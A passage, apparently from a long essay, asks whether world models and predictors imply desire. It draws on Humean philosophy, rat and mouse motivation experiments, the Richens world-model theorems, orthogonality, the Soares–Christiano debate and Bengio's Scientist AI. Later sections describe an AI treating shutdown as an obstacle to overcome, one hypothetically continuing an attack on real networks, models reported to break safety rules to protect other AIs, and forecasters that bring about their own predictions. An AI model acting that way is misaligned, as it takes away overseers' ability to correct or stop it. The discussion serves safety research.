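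Some of the theory's leading proponents disagree, describing a preference as a prior belief that the agent will get what it prefers. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this kind of statistics means any probability distribution, and that a distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it. The agent revises A and B to match the world but uses C to choose actions that change what it observes. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022), Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer accept that the mathematics has no term called "desire" but think parts of it can play the same role.

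The difference would matter less if the agent learned its preferences the same way as its beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 simulation by Sajid and others in which the agent came to prefer whatever it observed most often. When it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek them out. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a visitor who picks dishes at random in an Italian restaurant, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it is her favourite. Most people can tell after one bite whether they like a dish, and they can get tired of one they eat every night.

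Junker and colleagues conclude that if the theory's defenders keep a single kind of state and a single rule for updating it, they can't explain how people learn what is worth wanting, or how someone chooses between two equally attractive options. The defenders could explain more of human action by letting preferences change independently of beliefs, but that would bring back something that works like desire. This conclusion seems right for agents that plan with a table like C. It doesn't refute McDowell or Dancy, however, because Junker and colleagues allow table C to represent value judgements as well as urges.

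### Inferring an action from its result

Another way to avoid talk of desire is to treat planning as a problem of inference. In *planning as inference*, Van de Cruys and colleagues explain, the agent assumes that it has already observed the outcome it wants and works out which actions would most probably have produced it. For example, if the corridor agent starts out equally likely to go either way and assumes that it ended up warm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it went left:

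P(left | warm) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If the agent assumes that it ended up cold, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.89 that it went right. The predictions support both inferences equally well, and the assumed outcome determines which one the agent acts on. In an animal, evolution and experience may supply that assumption, while in a program the designer can write it in.

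*Return-conditioned sequence models* raise the same issue. Engineers train them on records of past behaviour that label each step with its *return*, the total reward that followed. The model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return. To use it, someone enters a high return, and the model outputs the kinds of actions that preceded high returns in the records. Strictly speaking, such a model is a policy and not a planner, since it doesn't compare predicted outcomes. People have already ranked the outcomes by deciding which results count as reward and which return to ask for. If the records of people walking down the corridor gave a return of 1 for ending up warm, a request for 1 would usually send the agent left, whereas the same request would usually send it right if they gave a return of 1 for ending up cold.

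Assuming an outcome is also not quite the same as pursuing it. If nine out of ten people in the records went right, two-thirds of those who ended up warm would have gone right, because so few people went left. A model that reproduced the records would usually go right when someone asked it for warmth. To find the action most likely to lead to warmth, it would have to correct for how often people went each way.

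### Curiosity as the only motive

If an agent must rank outcomes, perhaps it could rank them only by how much they would improve its world model. Its only motive would then be curiosity, and it would need no separate goals such as food or warmth. This would also be a different answer to the dark room problem, since the agent would leave once it had nothing more to learn there.

But curiosity is still a way of ranking outcomes, and engineers can define it in several ways. Some agents get a reward for prediction error, the same quantity that the agent in the dark room tries to reduce. Such an agent might never look away from a screen of random static, because it could never learn to predict the next image. Other agents get a reward for improving their predictions, so they would stop watching the static.

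*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards and three ways of training the world model in agents based on DreamerV3. The rewards fall into three families. Curiosity rewards are given for surprise, uncertainty or progress in learning, entropy rewards for visiting rarely seen states, and competency rewards for being able to produce different results reliably. While exploring, each agent acted only on its own intrinsic reward. The researchers used task rewards to train separate networks for testing the agents, and these rewards did not affect the world model or the exploration.

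The tests included Craftax, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, and 25 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies. The first test measured how well an agent could do a task after training for it only inside its world model. Curiosity gave the best results overall. On the body-control tasks, many agents matched one trained with the task's own reward. In Craftax, the best agent reached 51% of the performance of one trained that way, and many of the entropy and competency rewards were no more useful than exploring at random.

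The agents then trained on Craftax's own reward. After 500,000 steps, the best of them scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best agent had explored with *Never Give Up*, which rewards situations that are new both in the current episode and in the agent's whole history. Curiosity can therefore produce a world model that is useful for many purposes. The results also show that a motive can affect what a world model learns even when its reward never trains the model directly, because the motive determines what the agent experiences.

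But the researchers still had to supply a reward for every task. Curiosity led the agents to build a world model but gave them no other use for it. They might make a tool in Craftax because the result was new, but they had no reason to make it again once they could predict what would happen.

Improving predictions is even less plausible as the only human motive. Sun and Firestone point out that people replay favourite songs they know by heart, and that a dying person may take a trip she has always wanted to take, although neither activity is likely to improve long-term predictions. *Motivation needs cognition but is not just about cognition* (2025) similarly points out that sexual desire is not mainly a search for information.

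An agent whose only reward was improving its model would eventually learn the corridor's probabilities. After that, it would learn nothing from going either way, and it would have no reason to choose the warm room over the cold one, even if the cold was damaging it.

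## What animals and patients show when knowledge and motivation come apart

An engineer can reverse a planner's scores without changing its predictions. Psychologists can similarly change how much a rat values a food without changing what it knows about getting that food. If the rat then acts differently, its behavior must depend on more than that knowledge.

### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received another food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Psychologists usually create this aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. In the final test, the rats could press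 the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.

The rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than the controls. No food arrived during the test, so they couldn't have learned by pressing that the lever now led to something nasty. They had to combine a memory of what pressing used to bring with the food's new value. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests found the two aversions about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite or energy doesn't explain the difference.

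Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. It distinguishes actions that depend on their expected outcome from habits, in which the sight of the lever triggers pressing directly. A rat acting from habit would still press the lever despite the aversion, at least until it pressed and received the food.

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used experiments of this kind to decide when an animal's behaviour deserves an explanation by belief and desire. They proposed their criteria in 1990 and defended them in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). The action must depend on a belief about what it causes and on a desire for the result. Devaluation tests for the desire. To test for the belief, experimenters use *contingency degradation*, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes as delivering the same food independently of the action. A simple formula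 measures how much difference the action makes:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose pressing brings a pellet half the time and not pressing never does, so ΔP is 0.5. If the experimenter also starts delivering pellets half the time when the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to 0. The pellets taste as good as before, but a rat that presses to get them no longer has a reason to press.

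Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails such tests. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal because the signal had always preceded food. The experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, lost its food and eventually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed two cycles in 40 trials. If it had wanted the food and understood what pecking did, it would have stayed still. It seems to have learned that the signal meant food without using any knowledge of how pecking affected the food.

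Failing a test is harder to interpret than passing one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak devaluation procedure can make goal-directed actions look like habits, because anyone who still wants the outcome will keep working for it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report their finding in their title, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. The basic devaluation effect still appears in new settings. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had earned than after the same access to another flavour.

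### Learning what a food is worth

Experiments on *incentive learning* show that when an animal's needs change, its actions often don't change right away, even if it knows how to meet the new needs. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats did more of the action that had earned the solution only if they had previously been able to drink it while thirsty.

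The same thing happens with hunger. Rats that learned to press for food while hungry press less when full only after they have eaten that food on a full stomach. *Animal emotion* recounts an experiment by Bernard Balleine in which rats learned to work for unfamiliar foods while well fed. Making them hungry changed how much they pressed only if they had previously eaten one of the foods while hungry.

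The thirsty rat therefore knows which action brings the solution, but its need for water doesn't affect that action until tasting the solution updates the value it assigns to the solution. Before then, the rat resembles a Dreamer agent with an accurate world model and an out-of-date reward predictor.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether taste aversions work this way too. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats that had been ill once after drinking sucrose kept pressing for it until they tasted it again, but Robert Rescorla found that a single illness was enough to reduce pressing without another taste. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suspected that the answer depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for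 sucrose. Eight received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but performed the first just as often.

In a further experiment, every rat became ill straight after the sucrose, and half of them then tasted it again. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less, but tasting made no difference to the final action. The same change in the value of sucrose therefore affected the two actions by different routes, so a rat's evaluator is not a single table of scores that guides all its behaviour.

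A critic of Hume could welcome these results. A rat that drinks sugar solution while thirsty learns that the solution is good for thirst, which sounds like acquiring a belief. Dancy could say that this belief and the belief that pressing brings the solution together move the rat. Incentive learning shows that causal knowledge isn't enough to change the action, but the missing element could still be a belief about what is good.

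### A cue for salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a change in rats that learning about the outcome can't explain. The researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one lever emerged from the wall, with its own sound, the rat received a solution three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall preceded sugar solution, and a third preceded nothing. The rats received the liquids whether or not they pressed the levers.

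The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected them with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid.

When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it and began sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still showed almost no interest in the control lever. Salt this strong had always tasted disgusting to them. The researchers didn't give them the solution again until later that day, when the rats' signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues, rose to about 40 times the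 level on any earlier day. Five days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats had lost most of their attraction to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

The lever still predicted the same thing as before. The rats must still have connected it with salt, because a general increase in excitement would have made the control lever attractive too. Robinson and Berridge concede that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats find a metal lever attractive, but that wouldn't explain why salt deficiency changed their response to only one lever.

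They describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Leaving out the value of later events, it says:

Ṽ = r + log κ

Here Ṽ is the cue's present pull, r is its learned value and κ is the state of the body and brain. If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm adds about 3 and the pull becomes about +1. The formula shows how an old value and a new need could combine without further learning. It doesn't explain why the need affects salt and not sugar, so κ has to be specific to the cue.

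The injection gave the salt-deficient rat no new evidence about levers or the taste of salt. McDowell could say that the rat now sees the lever differently, but that change would have to come from the rat's need, which is close to what a Humean means by a desire.

The experiment is less informative about planning. Salt had arrived during training whatever the rats did, so nibbling the lever achieved nothing, and in this respect the rats were like the pigeon. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier reports that newly salt-deficient rats did not pursue actions that would bring salt until they had tasted it in that state. Other experiments did find an immediate increase in pressing, but in those the lever had its own association with salt and may have attracted the rats as a cue. A bodily need can apparently change how attractive a cue is at once, but it may affect planned actions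 only after incentive learning.

### Wanting, liking and expecting

Kent Berridge writes "wanting" in quotation marks to mean *incentive salience*, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, which is narrower than wanting in the everyday sense. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward, which researchers measure in rats by facial reactions to a taste. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, separate both from learning, which includes the expectation that the reward will come. Someone trying to give up smoking may feel drawn to a cigarette she doesn't expect to enjoy. According to *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2026 review, this pull can occur without conscious expectation of pleasure, and in addiction it can drive drug seeking even when liking has diminished.

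Salt deficiency increased both wanting and liking, so the salt experiment doesn't separate them. Changing the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, gives better evidence. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), a mutation left mice with 70% more dopamine at the junctions between nerve cells. The extra dopamine increased their motivation for a sweet reward but not their "liking" reactions to the taste of sugar. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson reviewed earlier work and tested what remained after dopamine depletion. They concluded that neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it depends on dopamine.

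Edmund Rolls criticizes this division. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his theory that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that the same specification makes an animal both work for a reward and enjoy receiving it. This would be efficient, because an animal that enjoyed food but never sought it would starve. The theory is also compatible with the results from the mutant mice, because one specification could feed two brain circuits, and a mutation could strengthen one circuit without the other.

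Dopamine's exact contribution to wanting is also unsettled. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) infused salt solution into rats' mouths and found that it provoked appetitive behaviour only when the rats were short of salt. Dopamine release followed a similar pattern, and in rats that reached satiety it dropped just before the behaviour did. This timing fits the idea that dopamine drives the appetite. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, didn't change salt appetite. That experiment tests the idea more directly, at least for this region, and its result counts against it.

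Incentive salience is only part of what philosophers mean by desire. A smoker's wish to quit is also a desire, and it is based on what she expects smoking to do to her. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* ties desire to the brain's reward system more generally.

### Mice that starve beside food

Zhou and Palmiter created mice that cannot make dopamine in the nerve cells that normally use it. The mice hardly moved and stopped feeding a few weeks after birth (*Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, 1995). Without treatment, they starve to death at three to four weeks (Hnasko, Szczypka and colleagues, *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents*, 2004). An injection of L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, got them moving within minutes, and they then ate more than normal mice. Restoring dopamine in one brain region, the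 striatum, to 10% of its normal level was enough for normal feeding, according to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*.

These mice could still learn where food was with no dopamine in their brains. In *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), researchers gave them caffeine, which made them active without restoring dopamine, and let them explore a T-shaped maze with food in it. On a later day the researchers gave them L-DOPA, and the mice showed that they had learned where the food was.

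The untreated mice may know about food and not want it, or they may want it and be unable to start acting. *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* supports the second reading. The mice came to prefer a place where they had received morphine, and they showed this preference when the researchers tested them on caffeine alone. So they could prefer one place to another, and act on that preference, without dopamine. Morphine isn't food, and choosing between two places may take little effort, but the result makes it hard to argue that a mouse's capacity for wanting depends entirely on dopamine.

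### Patients who start almost nothing

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can leave people in a comparable state. Neurologists call it *auto-activation deficit* or loss of psychic self-activation. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes patients who stay in the same place all day without speaking or doing anything on their own initiative. When someone prompts them, they can answer and act much more normally for a while. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose thinking and motivation recovered separately.

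Suppose such a patient sits still all afternoon but makes tea when his wife suggests it. He knows how to make tea. Perhaps tea has little value for him and he gets up to please her. Perhaps he values it but finds the effort too great until she encourages him. Or perhaps making tea never occurs to him, and her suggestion supplies a plan he couldn't produce himself.

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes goal-directed action as combining knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the result, and says that the knowledge, the value, or the combination can fail. Levy and Dubois favour something like a failure to combine them. On their account, which *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises, the damaged basal ganglia no longer amplify the signal that helps the prefrontal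 cortex select a thought or action. The patient still responds emotionally to a situation, but the link between a reward and the behaviour that would bring it weakens.

Varying the reward can help to tell these explanations apart. If effort alone were holding a patient back, a larger reward should sometimes outweigh it. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient with profound apathy after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia. The patient was insensitive to reward in two tests of decisions made with eye movements, which take very little effort. Dopamine treatment reversed this insensitivity. The patient's problem therefore seems to have included a weaker influence of value on action, not just the effort of moving. This is a single, very rare case, and other patients may differ.

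Value and effort may also be hard to separate in the brain. In *Contributions of the basolateral amygdala and nucleus accumbens* (2026), people did a memory task for rewards of different sizes. Throughout the task, activity in the two regions reflected the size of the reward, the mental effort required, or both. If the brain weighs reward and effort together, damage to these regions could make a reward seem smaller and the work seem harder at the same time.

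### From brains to planners in general

The experiments with the salt rats and the mice in the maze show that, in some brains, motivation can change or fail while knowledge survives. They are stronger evidence than Aristotle's example of the man who can't bring himself to leave a party, because the experimenters controlled what the animals had learned. But they don't show that motivation is a separate part of the brain. A single network could take the body's salt level and the sight of the lever as inputs, and learn or inherit a rule that makes it avoid the lever at one salt level and approach it at another. Changing the salt level would then reverse the network's behaviour, as the injection reversed the rats', even though no separate component of the network was the appetite.

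Animals also have reason to keep their knowledge usable when their motives change. A rat may need salt one day and water the next, and relearning where to find both each time would be inefficient. A program that only plays chess to win always has the same goal, so it can plan with a model that reward has shaped throughout, as MuZero does.

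## Whether skill at prediction or at long tasks brings aims with it

An artificial agent with many goals, like an animal whose needs change, needs knowledge that serves all of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody built one into it. The proof doesn't show that an agent with a world model has a goal.

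### Reading a world model off a policy

The agent in the proof is goal-conditioned, meaning that its policy takes a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. A goal can consist of several steps to complete in order, and the number of steps is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot will look for the engineer if the repair would probably fail, so its choice is evidence of how likely the repair is to work.

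An observer can estimate the probabilities from the agent's choices on enough either-or goals of this kind. Suppose the agent in the corridor has to go left ten times, coming back after each trip, and must first press one of two buttons. If it presses the blue button, it succeeds when more than k of the trips lead to the warm room. If it presses the red button, it succeeds when k or fewer do. Going left leads to the warm room with probability 0.9, so an agent that always chooses well presses blue for every k up to 8 and switches to red at k = 9. An observer who saw only which button the agent pressed for each k could infer that the probability is about 9/10. If it were 0.5, the agent would switch at k = 5. More trips would give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent might press the wrong button when both options were about equally likely to succeed, which would make the switching point less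 precise, but an observer could still find it approximately.

Richens and colleagues describe the agent's reliability with a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that an observer can extract from the policy. Theorem 1 states that, for n greater than 1:

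|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.045. If δ rises to 0.9, so that the agent may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the maximum error rises to 0.13. But if the same agent can handle goals of depth 10,001, the maximum error falls to 0.013. So an agent that does even a tenth as well as possible at very long tasks must have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the maximum error for the first agent is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

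The theorem assumes that the world is finite, that its probabilities are fixed, and that the agent can observe it completely and get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about reliability, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

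Theorem 2 covers agents that act only for the next step. Such an agent in the corridor goes left when asked for warmth and right when asked for cold. Its choices show that going left is more likely to lead to warmth, but it would make the same choices if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for immediate goals reveals no limits on the individual probabilities. An agent needs a world model in their sense only when it has to combine several steps.

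Neither theorem gives the agent a goal, and without a goal as input, the policy doesn't specify an action. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Because the method depends on seeing what the agent does when given different goals, it reveals least about an agent with one fixed goal. For example, an agent that always sought warmth could learn only to go left. The theorem therefore connects world models with the ability to pursue many goals, which is different from having a particular goal of one's own.

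### What behaviour leaves open about goals

Richens and colleagues present their result as the last side of a triangle. If one knows any two of an agent's model, goal and policy, there is a method for working out the third, at least in part:

| Known | Worked out | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Model and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goal and policy | Model | Theorem 1 |

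Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is harder than the table suggests. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even if one knows how the environment works and assumes that the agent acts perfectly. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that if an agent may choose its actions badly, an observer who knows only its policy can't separate what the agent wants from how well it pursues it. Suppose an agent in the corridor always goes left. It may want warmth and plan well, want cold and always choose the worst plan for getting it, or want nothing and just go left. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the perverse explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one.

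If someone swaps the rooms and the agent goes right once it has learned about the swap, it wasn't simply going left. But it could still want cold and consistently choose actions that work against getting it. We can dismiss that possibility for a rat, because animals that consistently worked against their own needs would have died out. For a trained network, knowing what the training rewarded gives us some similar reason to dismiss it, though training can produce aims that its designers didn't intend.

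Behaviour that looks *as if* an agent were maximising something is also weak evidence of a goal. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to fit a world model and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. Behavioural wanting is a stricter standard, because such an agent wouldn't reliably bring about the same outcome.

### Which goals intelligence allows

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals, the ones it doesn't pursue for the sake of anything else, can in principle vary independently. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom's main reason is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal.

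He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he doesn't think irrational preferences are an exception. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Even if the preference is irrational, the man could be excellent at predicting which choice leads to which pain and at arranging his week accordingly.

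Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits well with Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone, but doesn't depend on that view. Bostrom accepts that some moral truths might motivate anyone who fully understood them. A machine could still be very good at planning without that understanding. McDowell could agree, since the unhelpful party guest in his example knew the facts without fully appreciating them.

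Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Since planning requires an evaluator, his orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have. It doesn't settle whether something could predict extremely well without having any goals, or which goals a given training method will produce. Bostrom notes that an agent with a particular combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible but very hard to build. A particular kind of training might almost always produce agents with the same few goals, even though other goals are possible.

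### Why long tasks might require wanting

Soares's argument is about what we should expect of capable systems, not about which systems are possible. A long task in the real world involves so many surprises that a plan covering them all would be impossibly large. In a biological experiment, for example, each result may call for a different next experiment, and some results may require new concepts. To finish the task, a system has to notice each obstacle, get past it and return to the same target. If it drifted towards a new target after every setback, it would rarely reach the original one. Soares concludes that we should expect systems that succeed at such tasks to show behavioural wanting.

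He adds that a system may not want exactly what its training selected for. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but it did so by giving them desires for food, warmth and friends, and people later invented contraception. An AI could similarly acquire aims that produced good results in training but different results afterwards. If it became good enough at overcoming obstacles, it would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

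The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X. His test is to ask the same system which action would maximise Y. If it gives equally good advice about Y, it is using a general skill at working out consequences and hasn't shown any attachment to X. Another participant suggested asking again whenever something unexpected happens. The system could then help someone finish a long task by repeatedly answering a short question, without ever needing a complete plan.

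Soares's side responded that even a chess program can't list all its moves at the start of a game, because they depend on what the opponent does. They argued that an adviser that must see every new development and supply every next move is doing the agent's work, so calling it an adviser doesn't make it safe.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Suppose a simple program stores the instruction "get X", sends it to a language model with each new observation, and carries out the model's answers. The program and model together keep pursuing X past obstacles, so the combined system wants X in the behavioural sense. The model would do the same for Y if someone edited the stored instruction. RoboJEPA persists for a similar reason, since its camera image changes at every step but its goal photograph stays the same. Soares's argument makes it likely that something in a successful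 system holds the target steady, but it doesn't show that the predictor does this or that the target would be hard to change.

Christiano thinks the danger depends on whether someone can redirect a system by giving it a different instruction. If they can, its wants are under control, and most arguments about dangerous AI depend on the assumption that they aren't. Some of Soares's defenders agreed that an AI would be safer if people could see and change its wants, but said it would still have them.

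They also disagreed about how far ahead a system's wants must reach. One participant imagined an AI that works on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. Such an AI might learn to aim for a good rating this hour and not care how the project turned out. The long-term aim would be the rater's. But training on hourly ratings might produce worse results than training on the finished project. If so, companies would have a reason to train on final outcomes. Christiano expects that systems which earn high reward in many situations may come to want reward, or something that usually goes with it. He attributes this to general competence and the training signal, not specifically to skill at long tasks.

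Suppose engineers ask an AI to break into a simulated computer network, but a set-up mistake connects the AI to real networks, and it continues despite signs that they are real. That would support Soares's view of whole systems, because the AI would keep pursuing its target despite a good reason to stop. But people would have assigned the target, so the case wouldn't be good evidence of hidden long-term aims. It would show that choosing a system's task may not be enough to control what the system does.

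### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio's *Scientist AI* is an attempt to build a capable predictor without aims. The first version, in *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, has one component that generates theories of cause and effect to explain the data and another, the *inference machine*, that uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions. The proposal defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that estimates probabilities from data is not. The second program would acquire a preference if someone made it give one category twice the weight of another, which is like adding scores for warm and cold to the corridor agent's predictions.

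Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) followed with a formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor starts with a broad set of assumptions about how the world might work, and training brings its answers closer to those that Bayes' rule would give for a fixed set of data. The training must not depend on what happens when people use those answers. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change would not improve its training score.

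Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues compare predictors that are equally far from the ideal answers and prove a limit on this risk:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. For example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues haven't measured either number, but they argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards harm.

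Even if the inequality holds, C might not be small. Networks that pursue goals internally might also be unusually good at prediction, in which case training would favour them without anyone rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor with a harmful goal would have to make coordinated errors about harm, which training penalises. They concede that it might hold beliefs it couldn't express in words, and that these could escape detection. The proof also doesn't cover people misusing an honest predictor or building an agent around it.

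### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor could acquire something like an aim if its forecasts affected events. Suppose depositors read a forecast of the chance that their bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, they stay calm and the actual chance is 5%. If it is 50% or higher, they withdraw their money and the actual chance rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would therefore both be accurate.

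The two forecasts wouldn't score equally well, however. Under the usual logarithmic penalty for inaccuracy, the average penalty would be about 0.20 for a forecast of 5% and 0.06 for a forecast of 99%, because the second leaves less uncertainty about what will happen. A system that learned from the scores of its published forecasts could learn to announce 99%, and the bank would probably fail. Nobody would have given the system a goal about banks, but rewarding accuracy would have made it favour the more predictable outcome, much as an agent that minimised surprise would favour a dark room.

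Scientist AI avoids this incentive by training on records that the predictor's answers can't affect. The predictor also has to answer hypothetical questions about its own forecasts, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 5%. A consistent forecast q then satisfies:

q = Q(failure | the published forecast is set to q)

Here Q is the predictor's estimate. Both 5% and 99% satisfy the equation, so a separate program has to choose which to publish. Bengio and colleagues want that program to follow explicit criteria, such as safety, that people can check. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest that it could choose the forecast that commits least about the future, which would be 5% here. Under either rule, the program would in effect choose between the bank's survival and its failure, so the system would still contain a ranking,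 though in code that people can read. Fornasiere and colleagues also acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues rule out one natural way of improving a forecaster, which is to choose between versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, because a version that caused the bank failures it predicted would look very accurate. The researchers do allow later training runs to include what happened after release as ordinary data.

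### Learning from people who want things

Most of the text an AI could use to learn about the world comes from people who wrote it to persuade, sell, amuse, get help or achieve some other goal. A model that learns to continue such text can also learn to continue pursuing those goals. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation of human drives might explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even when this didn't help with the user's task.

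Scientist AI's designers propose to label the text before training. From the sentence "The Earth is flat", the predictor would learn that a particular person wrote it at a certain place and time. It would treat the shape of the Earth as a separate question and estimate the answer from all the evidence. Similarly, it would treat a plea not to be switched off as something a person or program had said. It would try to explain the plea, as a novelist can explain why her thief wants the jewels, instead of learning to make such pleas itself.

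But a predictor that models the thief accurately enough can also be used to generate the thief's next move. Bengio and colleagues argue that someone could recover ordinary text prediction from their system by repeatedly asking how likely each possible next word is. The resulting text would imitate the writer, including the writer's pursuit of goals. Labelling the text would keep the predictor from adopting those goals, but the predictor would still contain information about how people act on them. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues propose blocking questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug.

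Bengio and colleagues also specify what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a complete method. They assume the predictor will learn to distinguish what is true from what people say, even in subjects where it mostly sees people's claims, and they accept that experiments would have to confirm this. In their design, the predictor doesn't start from an existing language model, which may already have learned to imitate human drives. The 2025 proposal includes a quicker option that does start from one, which would give up some of the protection against such imitation.

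### Adding a goal from outside

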